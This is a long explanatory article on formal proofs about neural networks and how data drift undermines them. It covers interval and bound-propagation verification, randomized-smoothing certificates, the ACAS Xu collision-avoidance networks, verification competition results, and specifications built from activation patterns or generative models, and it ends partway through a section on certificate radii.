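# Formal proofs about neural networks under data drift, and what monitoring can restore

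## What a proof about a neural network states

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which engineers set by training it on examples. A proof covers every input in a stated set, even an infinite one, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Such proofs are wanted mainly in fields like aviation and medicine, where a rare wrong answer can kill. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose earlier certification included 1.5 million simulated encounters. They judged even that number insufficient for a neural network, which accepts a continuum of inputs and can fail between any two tested points.

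Every proof about a neural network shows that if the input lies in a certain set, the output has a certain property. After deployment, the data drift as cameras age and seasons change, and new inputs may no longer lie in that set. The usual response is monitoring, in which a second program watches the system in use and raises an alarm when a condition of the proof seems to have failed. How much of the guarantee an alarm can restore depends on exactly what was guaranteed.

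### Networks, specifications and verifiers

A network is a function f that turns n input numbers into m output numbers. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Within any region of inputs where no ReLU switches between these two modes, the network is a linear function. This makes proofs about it feasible, but they take a lot of computation because there are so many possible combinations of modes.

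A specification pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. The survey *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) writes these as a precondition φ_pre and a postcondition φ_post, and the claim to be proved is that for all x, if x satisfies φ_pre, then the network's output f(x) satisfies φ_post. For example, the precondition might be "no colour value differs from this photograph by more than 1/255 of the full range", and the postcondition "the top label is still *stop sign*". Once the claim is proved, the inputs that satisfy φ_pre form the proved region.

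A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns one of three verdicts: proved, refuted (with a counterexample), or unknown. It is sound if it returns "proved" only when the network meets the specification, and complete if it never returns "unknown". Soundness matters more than completeness because an incomplete verifier sometimes gives no answer, while an unsound one can give a false proof. Real tools are close to sound but not fully so, partly because a proof about a network in exact real arithmetic may not hold for the network that actually runs, which uses rounded arithmetic.

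Data drift is a change in the probability distribution from which a system's cases are drawn. Each case is a pair (x, a), where x is the input and a is the correct answer. The distribution factors into P(x), the probability of each input, and P(a | x), the probability that a is the correct answer given x. Drift in the inputs is a change in P(x), as when a road-camera model trained on summer images starts to receive images of snow. Drift in the relation is a change in P(a | x), as when a new strain of a disease means that the same blood values now call for a different diagnosis. The two can happen together, and they undermine a proof in different ways.

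### A proof worked by hand

The running example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey starts from two ReLU units, one fed with the sum of two inputs and one with their difference. Subtracting one unit from the other gives a network small enough to verify on paper:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the specification is that if x₁ and x₂ are both within r of 0.5, then y is greater than 0. The simplest method of proof is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it and computes the network's operations on those ranges one at a time. For r = 0.1, the proof is as follows.

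1. Both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6].
2. Their sum lies in [0.8, 1.2] and their difference in [−0.2, 0.2].
3. ReLU leaves the first range alone and turns the second into [0, 0.2].
4. So y is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Since 0.6 is above zero, the property holds at every point of the square, and the proof took a few additions. For general r, the same steps give y ≥ 1 − 4r, which is positive only when r is below 0.25. For r of 0.25 or more, the method returns "unknown".

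The limit of 0.25 comes from interval arithmetic. When x₁ is at least x₂, the network's two terms combine to (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. When x₁ is smaller, the second unit outputs zero and y is x₁ + x₂. In both cases the minimum over the square is 1 − 2r, so the property is true for every r below 0.5, twice the size that interval arithmetic can handle. Step 4 loses precision because it pairs the smallest possible sum with the largest possible difference. The sum is smallest when both inputs are low, but the difference is largest when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, so no single point in the square gives both. The method pairs them anyway because it has reduced each unit to a range, which doesn't record that the units share their inputs.

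Better verifiers keep that information for longer. Bound propagation carries linear formulas through the network instead of ranges. If a unit's input z can fall anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here l = −2r and u = 2r, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most r + (x₁ − x₂)/2. Substituting gives y ≥ x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − r, whose minimum over the square is 1 − 3r. This bound is tighter because the x₁ terms from the two units now partly cancel. Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives two halves in which every unit is exactly linear, and the bound computed on each half is the true minimum.

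| r | Lower bound on y from intervals | From linear bounds | After one split (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with n undecided units can need 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In their experiments, however, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

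### Certificates and error rates

A proof over a region is one of three guarantees that people often confuse. Another is the certificate, which covers a neighbourhood of a single input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a network locally robust at x if its top answer equals the correct label y for every x′ within a distance ε of x. They also define the maximal safe radius as the largest distance from x within which the answer stays the same as at x. Unlike local robustness, this definition doesn't require the answer to be correct.

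For large networks, computing such a radius with a verifier is often too slow. Randomized smoothing gets around this by certifying a modified classifier. To classify x, it adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original network f on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer:

g(x) = the class k that maximises P[f(x + δ) = k], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

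Let p₁ be the probability of the winning class and p₂ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer of g cannot change within a certified radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and distance means ordinary straight-line distance. Since p₂ can be at most 1 − p₁, there is a simpler and slightly looser version, which *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also derives: R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

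Moving x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Two Gaussian clouds a short way apart overlap heavily, so the winning share cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ). This bound stays above one half, and the winner keeps its majority, until d reaches the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 for a winning share of 99% and zero for a share of 50%.

Cohen and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and obtained a classifier that was both correct and certified on 49% of test images against any change of length below 0.5. A length of 0.5 corresponds to changing one colour value of one pixel by 127 of its 255 levels and nothing else. Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a real network, so the radius is based on an estimate from samples and has a small chance of being wrong, which is why *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense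 via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) calls the framework probabilistic. The formula also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Its correctness is a separate premise, which that paper's version of the result states explicitly by assuming that g classifies x correctly.

The remaining guarantee is a statistical bound on the average error rate. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 labelled cases drawn independently from the distribution it will face. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the probability of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So with 95% confidence the error rate is below 0.1%. This method needs no access to the weights and works for a network of any size, which is a large practical advantage over the other two. But it guarantees nothing about any particular input, and an adversary who can choose inputs will choose ones the network gets wrong. It also requires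 future cases to come from the same distribution as the test cases. Conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to build sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate, relies on much the same assumption.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What has to be true in use |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over a region | The output has the property for every input in the region | The input lies in the region |
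| Certificate for one input | The answer is constant within radius R of that input | The disturbance is smaller than R, in the distance the certificate uses |
| Statistical bound | Errors are rarer than a stated rate, with stated confidence | New cases come from the same distribution as the test cases |

Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a hybrid called quantitative verification, which proves that the postcondition holds on at least some fraction of a region, say 99%. The fraction refers to the region's volume. The inputs a network receives are not spread evenly over the region, so it could satisfy such a theorem and still fail on most of them.

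### The collision-avoidance networks

Much of what the field knows about proofs over regions comes from work on one family of networks, built for ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system under development in the United States. It was designed around a lookup table that mapped sensor measurements to advice, but the table needed over 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues explain that developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB.

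Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Which of the 45 networks is used depends on the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and on the previous advisory. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where weak means a turn of 1.5 degrees per second and strong means 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total.

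Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold if the intruder is far away and much slower. Two others require that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. In 2017, verifying the first of these specifications on 41 of the 45 networks took a total of about 110 hours of computation, and the tool timed out on the other four.

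The refutations were as informative as the proofs. In one case the tool found an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table. The discrepancy had also shown up in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain. In another case the tool refuted a specification for 35 networks, but people decided on reflection that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the specification had not allowed for their strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A specification is somebody's attempt to write down what safe behaviour is, and it can be wrong or incomplete. None of the ten specifications requires that an aircraft which follows the advice will avoid a collision, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

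### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Nine years later, ACAS Xu is an easy benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual competition that runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, proving 139 and refuting 47, within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. An instance is one network with one specification and a time limit.

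Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP in 2026, up from seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, as in the worked example, and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182.

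The 94% figure makes the field look somewhat better than it is. Nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of those instances and 91% of the rest. The people who proposed the benchmarks also chose the instances. Some left out cases that a simple method could already prove, and others left out cases with known counterexamples. The 94% figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a verifier will succeed on a network taken from industry.

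The difficulty of a proof depends more on the network's architecture and the width of the input region than on the number of parameters. The largest network in the main track, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, some of which let only a single pixel vary. On two cut-down vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, the same tool proved only 123 of 200 instances, even though each colour value could move by just 1/255 of its range. No tool proved any specification for a set of traffic-sign networks with binary weights, and the best tool refuted 36 of the 45.

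Training a network to be easier to verify allows more of its answers to be proved correct, but lowers its accuracy. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a network trained for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value was right on 84% of test images, and the verifier could prove that its answer stayed correct under every such change for 66%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

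Proofs about networks that classify text have a different limitation. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network sorts these lists into two classes, for instance whether or not the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier proves facts about boxes of such lists, each built around rewordings of one known sentence. The proof does not establish whether a new rewording will fall inside any of the boxes.

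The verifiers themselves may be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from the usual searches. ACT, which finished tenth, reported all 200 vision-transformer instances as proved, 77 more than the winner. Some suspicion seems fair, because the benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers elsewhere. ACT may also have found a better method. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI coding assistant over two months. It drew no penalties, which is encouraging but does not establish that it is sound. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is to require tools to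 output proofs that a separate program can check.

### What drift does to a theorem

For the small network, the theorem guarantees that y is positive whenever both inputs lie within 0.1 of 0.5. Suppose that after a year in service the second input has drifted and the pair (0.5, −0.1) arrives. The first unit outputs 0.4 and the second 0.6, so y is −0.2 and the property fails. The theorem is still true, because it covers only a square of inputs and this point is outside it. The pair (0.9, 0.9) is also outside the square, but there y is 1.8, which is fine. An input outside the proved region has no guarantee, but its output may still be right, and the theorem alone gives no way to tell whether it is.

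Drift in the relation between inputs and correct outputs works differently, because the inputs can stay inside the region. Suppose the aircraft around a drone become faster at turning. The five numbers that describe an encounter look the same as before, and each proof about the ACAS Xu networks still applies. The networks therefore still give the proven advice, but that advice may no longer be safe. A faulty sensor causes a different problem. If the measured distance is too long, the theorem holds for the reported encounter, but the real one may lie in another region or in none.

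In all these cases the proof is still valid, and rerunning the verifier on the old specification would return the same verdict. But drift has removed the conditions that made the theorem useful, which are facts about the world that no verifier checked.

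## Why drifted inputs fall outside the proved region

The specifications for ACAS Xu cover wide ranges of inputs because engineers could write them in terms of distance, angle and speed. Nobody knows how to do this for photographs. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and no manageable set of conditions on those numbers picks out the pictures of dogs. People who verify image classifiers therefore start from pictures whose labels they know, and try to prove that the network answers correctly in a small neighbourhood of each one. The proofs apply to a new picture only if it falls inside one of these neighbourhoods. New pictures tend to fall outside them even without drift, and drift makes this more likely.

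### Boxes around known pictures

The neighbourhood is usually a box. A box of half-width ε around an image x contains every image x′ in which no single value differs from its counterpart in x by more than ε:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest difference in any one value, where values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the customary half-widths, which are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes).

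In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report that no MNIST test image lay in such a box around any training image. As evidence, they compared all pairs of images that show the same digit. Even the closest pair in each class was well over 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest half-width in the 2021 verification competition.

The distances are this large because the measure depends only on the pixel that differs most between two images. If one person's pen stroke runs slightly to the left of another's, some pixel is ink in one image and paper in the other. That pixel alone can put the images nearly 1 apart, although anyone would read both as the same digit.

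Wider boxes would not have helped much on these networks. Geng and colleagues show a test image of the digit 1 and the training image closest to it. They also show an adversarial example, an image deliberately altered to make the network fail. It lies only 0.2 from the training image, but the network classifies it as an 8. A sound verifier cannot prove any box that contains this example, so the provable box around the training image must extend less than 0.2 from it. The test image is farther away than that, so it falls outside the box. Geng and colleagues call such specifications overfitted, by analogy with a network that has memorised its training examples.

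The 0% figure from Geng and colleagues depends on the half-width of the boxes. Networks trained to be provably robust can have proved boxes with a half-width of 0.3 on MNIST, six times as wide as theirs, and they did not count how many test images boxes of that size would contain. The number is probably still very small, since two people's strokes rarely line up closely enough to keep every pixel within 0.3.

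Certified accuracy, the field's main measure of success, is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network's answer stays correct throughout a box around the image. A certified accuracy of 66% means that 66 of every 100 test images have such a box, but it is no reason to expect the next image from the camera to fall inside one. An operator could have the verifier draw a new box around each image as it arrives, but nobody has checked that image's label, so the verifier could not prove that the answer is correct.

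### What slightly more light does to an image

Suppose a camera drifts so that its pictures come out a little brighter, and each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image rises by 0.05. That is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels, and many people would not notice it. (Values already close to white would stop at 1, which the calculation ignores.)

The largest change in any pixel value is 0.05. The two usual boxes for such images have half-widths of 8/255 (about 0.031) and 2/255 (about 0.008), so the brighter image lies outside both. The narrower box would have to be more than six times as wide to contain it.

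Certificates from randomized smoothing use straight-line distance, which adds up the squares of all the changes:

distance = √(3,072 × 0.05²) = 55.4 × 0.05 ≈ 2.77

Certified radii are usually far smaller than the shifts drift causes. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports its CIFAR-10 results at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Even a radius of 1.0 allows a uniform brightening of only 1/55.4 of the pixel range, which is less than 5 of the 255 levels. A radius of 0.25 allows about one level.

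The same brightening moves larger pictures farther, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of values. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values and moves by 19.4. The ImageNet results in the same paper stop at a radius of 2.0. One method, which combines smoothing with training on adversarial examples, certified 45% of test images at a radius of 1.0 and 28% at 2.0.

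Straight-line distance is better suited to changes that affect few values. A radius of 1.0 allows any single value to change from black to white, which the 8/255 box excludes. But an ageing or badly exposed camera shifts every value slightly, and over thousands of values these shifts add up to a large distance.

Camera movement is even harder to cover than changes in brightness. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, concerns a robot's camera indoors. Its proposers move a simulated camera by a set amount, record the lowest and highest value each pixel takes along the way, and use these values as the sides of the box. Ladner and colleagues report movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, which is less than the camera would move if someone brushed against its tripod.

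### Why the box cannot simply grow

A box of half-width 0.05 would contain the brighter picture, but the verifier is the first obstacle to proving the property over a wider box. A wider box gives every unit in the network a wider range of possible inputs, and the errors in the verifier's bounds grow with that range. In the two-unit example, interval arithmetic could prove the property only up to half the width for which it was true. More units can also have inputs on either side of zero, so the verifier has to split more cases. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that despite considerable progress, difficult properties often remain infeasible to verify within a reasonable computing budget.

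Past a certain width, the property becomes false, so faster verifiers would not help. The adversarial example at a distance of 0.2 sets such a limit for one network and one image. Another limit applies to every network. A box of half-width 0.5 around any image contains the uniformly mid-grey image, since every value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5. A network can give the grey image only one label, so at that width it cannot be robust for both a cat and a ship. More generally, a network can be robust for two images with different labels only if their boxes do not overlap.

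Within these limits, engineers can train a network so that wider boxes become provable. Ordinary training reduces a loss, which is a penalty for wrong answers on the training images. Certified training adds a penalty for what might go wrong elsewhere in the box. For each training image, interval arithmetic computes a bound on the worst output anywhere in the box, and training adjusts the weights until even this worst case favours the right label. MTL-IBP, one of the strongest methods that Kaulen and colleagues compare, minimises

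α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv

The true worst loss in the box is at least L_adv, the loss at the worst point that a simulated attack finds, and at most L_ver, the loss computed from the interval bounds. The setting α therefore controls how pessimistic the training is.

As the earlier CIFAR-10 figures showed, this training costs accuracy on ordinary pictures. A plausible reason is that a provably robust network has to ignore any difference smaller than the box, and some small differences help to tell a cat from a dog. The full results that Ladner and colleagues give for the six networks, all trained with MTL-IBP, also show how many cases α,β-CROWN left undecided. It spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network:

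| Pictures and half-width | Network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Proved for the whole box | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

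Widening the box from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points, and the wider box is still too narrow to cover the brightening in the example. At 2/255, the verifier leaves some cases undecided, so the wide network's true robustness could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. It may therefore be more robust than the standard network, whose range is 66.0% to 72.6%. At 8/255, the verifier decides nearly every case, and most of the unproved boxes belong to pictures that the network misclassifies or that have counterexamples nearby.

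Better figures than these are possible. Each row is one compromise between two goals, and a different α would give another. Kaulen and colleagues searched over many training settings at once and often found combinations that beat published results on both measures. They also concluded that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers claimed, especially for wide boxes. At 8/255, a rival approach designs the network itself to limit how fast its output can change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" at that width, so the best certified accuracy there is probably above 35%.

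Better training will raise these percentages, but much of the difficulty comes from the shape of the region, which training does not change. The brightened picture is one corner of the box of half-width 0.05. The box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and nearly all of the others look like the original under faint static that no camera would produce. To cover the brightened picture, a verifier has to rule out failures at all of them. Researchers have therefore looked for regions that follow the data more closely.

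### Specifications made from activation patterns

Geng and colleagues replace the box with a condition on the network's internal state. For a given input, each ReLU unit is on if it outputs a positive number and off otherwise. Two images of the same digit can be far apart pixel by pixel and still switch on many of the same units. An activation pattern requires some units to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. The specification for the digit 1 requires the network to classify every input that follows the digit-1 pattern as a 1.

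The pattern comes from the training images by simple counting:

1. Choose a threshold δ, above 0.5 and at most 1.
2. Run all the training images of one digit through the network, and count for each unit how many of them switch it on.
3. Put the unit on the "must be on" list if the share is at least δ.
4. Put it on the "must be off" list if the share is at most 1 − δ.
5. Leave all other units free.

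A verifier, such as the Marabou tool that Geng and colleagues used, then tries to prove the specification. The pattern makes the proof easier because the listed units need no splitting.

Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter, which can seem backwards. At δ = 1 a unit gets onto a list only if all the training images agree about it, so the lists are short and easy to satisfy. At δ = 0.9 many more units qualify, and an image has to match all of them. Adding up the counts that Geng and colleagues give for each digit shows the effect on the 10,000 MNIST test images:

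| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern | Images of the digit 1 that follow its pattern (of 1,135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 | 1,124 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 | 959 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 | 456 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 | 126 |

At δ = 1.00 the patterns cover almost all images, but little can be proved from them. For any two digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that followed both patterns, and the network cannot give such an input both labels. At δ = 0.99 they proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits. They also proved the full specification for the digit 1, so every possible image that follows its pattern gets the label 1, however far it is from the training images. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%.

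The 84% figure is for the digit that is easiest to cover, although the paper's abstract presents it as a figure for MNIST. Over all ten digits, 78% of test images follow their own pattern at this threshold, which is useful only if the verifier has proved something about that pattern. For the digit 9, Marabou found an input that followed the pattern but to which the network gave at least as high a score for 4 as for 9. The specification for 9 is therefore false at δ = 0.99, and making it true would require a stricter pattern that covers fewer images. Even so, proving anything about 84% of a digit's unseen images is a large advance on 0%.

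The theorem for the digit 1 covers the label the network gives, not what the image shows. Random static that followed the pattern would also provably get the label 1. The link between the pattern and real handwriting is statistical. None of the 8,865 test images of other digits followed the digit-1 pattern. By the same reasoning as for error rates, the true share of other digits that follow it is below about 1 in 3,000, with 95% confidence. This is good evidence while new images come from the same source as the test images, but drift weakens it as it does any other error rate.

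The method has so far worked less well on harder data such as CIFAR-10, where no usable pattern existed at δ = 1.00. Geng and colleagues therefore combined stricter patterns with boxes, and required the network to classify correctly every point that lay in the box and followed the pattern. They chose seven images with known adversarial examples. With δ = 0.90 and a half-width of 0.12, Marabou proved the combined property for three of the seven, checking each against only one wrong label. A box of that half-width easily contains the brightened image from the earlier calculation, but a proof would cover that image only if it still followed the pattern. The paper does not report what share of CIFAR-10 test images follow their patterns.

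Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, tried to widen the patterns by removing units that the proof doesn't need. Their basic algorithm frees one unit at a time, reruns the verifier, and leaves the unit free if the proof still succeeds. Their ACAS Xu example uses a region of head-on encounters in which the right advice is a weak left turn. Boxes around three example encounters covered 4% of that region. A pattern shared by the three examples covered 11%, a pattern learned from the whole region covered 26%, and removing unnecessary units raised this to 32%. About two thirds of the region therefore remained uncovered, even though the network has only five inputs. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate which units matter, but existing tools couldn't verify the result.

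Activation patterns are useful against unforeseen drift because nobody has to describe the drift in advance. If a smear on the lens leaves all the units listed in a pattern in their usual states, the theorem still applies. The system can check this for each input by reading the units' states as it computes the answer, which is why engineers also use such patterns as alarms. The experiments used undrifted data, so it is unknown how many images would still follow their pattern after a drift. About 16% of undrifted images of the digit 1 already fail to follow theirs, and a drift strong enough to matter would probably raise that share.

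### Specifications that contain a generative model

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, include a description of the drift itself in the specification. Nobody can write a formula for how snow changes a photograph of a street sign, but a generative model (a network that produces images) can learn the change from examples. One of the drifts they studied is shear, which slants a digit sideways.

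1. Train a generative model G on examples of the drift. G takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces a drifted version of x. Different codes give different amounts and kinds of drift.
2. Define the set of drifted versions of x to be covered:

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are learned functions that give the typical code for the image and its spread. The number δ sets how far from typical the drift may be. (It has nothing to do with the threshold δ for activation patterns.)

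3. Connect G to the classifier, so that the image G produces becomes the classifier's input. The result is one larger network.
4. Hold x fixed, and have a verifier prove that this larger network gives the correct label for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

The neighbourhood now consists of latent codes instead of pixel values. In the verification competition's version of this problem, the network has 792 inputs, of which 784 hold the fixed image and eight hold the code. The verifier therefore explores eight directions, all of which correspond to some version of the drift, and can ignore the many kinds of pixel noise that a pixel box includes.

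The last layer of G is one technical obstacle. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, generative models usually end with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve. No finite number of splits makes this curve exactly linear, and G has one sigmoid for each value in the image. Wu and colleagues start by enclosing each curve between two straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample, their program tests it on the real network. If the real network also violates the property, the counterexample is genuine and the search ends. Otherwise, the counterexample exists only because the lines are too loose, so the program adds a bent line that excludes it and tries again. For one pair of networks on sheared digits, this refinement raised the average δ that the tool could prove from 0.139 to 0.157.

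Wu and colleagues then tested ordinarily trained classifiers on 100 correctly classified images for each drift. The table gives the number of images for which the tool proved the property within 20 minutes:

| Pictures | Drift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
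| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Most of these proofs still hold at δ = 0.5 for changes of brightness, contrast and blur, which leave the shapes in a picture where they were. Almost none hold for scale, shear and rotation, which move ink from one pixel to another. The brightness results show how much a box can understate a network's robustness, since the tool could prove most of these classifiers' answers even though they had no special training. However, δ counts spreads of a learned code and has no physical unit, so an engineer can't tell from a proof at δ = 0.5 how many levels of brightness are safe. The same δ can also mean a mild shear but a strong blur.

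Knowing the drift in advance also helps in training. An ordinarily trained classifier was right on 97.9% of clean test digits but only 71.6% of the sheared digits that G produced. When Wu and colleagues added generated images to the training data, accuracy rose to 96.5% on sheared digits and fell only to 97.2% on clean ones. The share of images they could certify at δ = 0.1 rose from 62% to 87%. This is a much better trade-off than certified training achieves for boxes, although MNIST is an easy test and the comparison might be less favorable on photographs.

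The Marabou team proposed the shear problem as a benchmark, and it was still in the main track of the 2026 competition, with 72 instances and five minutes for each. Proving robustness to one learned drift is therefore now routine enough to test general-purpose verifiers. But the benchmark still covers only one drift, on small grey images of digits, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only classifiers smaller than the popular architectures.

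The most serious weakness is that the theorem covers exactly the images that G can produce. If G has learned shear badly, the proof is about something other than shear. Wu and colleagues rely on earlier work by Wong and Kolter, who showed that under favourable conditions some code with a small ‖z‖ brings G's output within a small distance β of the real drifted image, with high probability. Wu and colleagues accept that these conditions may not hold in practice, and they want people to inspect the generated images and the counterexamples. An engineer can look at the counterexample from a failed proof and judge whether the classifier or G is at fault, but a successful proof produces no counterexample that could reveal a problem with G.

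Even a good G leaves real drifted inputs outside the proved region. The code has eight numbers, so S(x) is at most an eight-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions. A real slanted digit will nearly always differ slightly from every point on that surface, so the theorem does not apply to it. A margin of width β in every pixel would cover these small differences, but the specification has no such margin, and adding one would bring back the pixel box and its difficulties. The set S(x) also starts from a known clean image, and a digit by a new writer, slanted or not, is usually not a drifted version of any image in the proof. The original coverage problem therefore remains. The method still provides good evidence that the classifier tolerates this kind of change, and that evidence is useful even for inputs the theorem does not cover.

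A generative model offers no guarantee against drift that nobody foresaw, because G can learn only changes that somebody has collected examples of. A model of snow and fog does not help when the signs themselves look different. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark includes a network trained on German road signs, which classifies 96% of German test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that its accuracy is 88% on Belgian signs and 82% on Chinese ones, even after the benchmark's proposers removed the signs with no German equivalent. Engineers who notice such a change can collect pictures, train a new G and repeat the proof, but the system runs without a proof until they finish. Wu and colleagues warn that collecting the pictures may be expensive.

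## What robustness certificates are worth on drifted data

When a network is proved robust within a box around a training picture, the next picture from the camera rarely falls inside that box. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by computing a new certificate centred on each picture as it arrives. A foggy photograph therefore gets its own certified radius, however far it is from the training data.

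Drift can still shrink such a certificate's radius until it covers almost nothing. It can also leave a large radius around a wrong answer, because the calculation never uses the correct label.

### How the radius shrinks

The radius depends on the noise level σ and on the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the top class. Drift usually lowers that share. For example, a network may recognise a clear stop sign in nearly every noisy copy but a foggy one in only some. The table applies the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5. The last column gives the largest uniform brightening, out of 255 levels, that each radius covers in a 32 × 32 colour picture.

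| Winning share | Certified radius | Brightening covered (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.55 | 7.1 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

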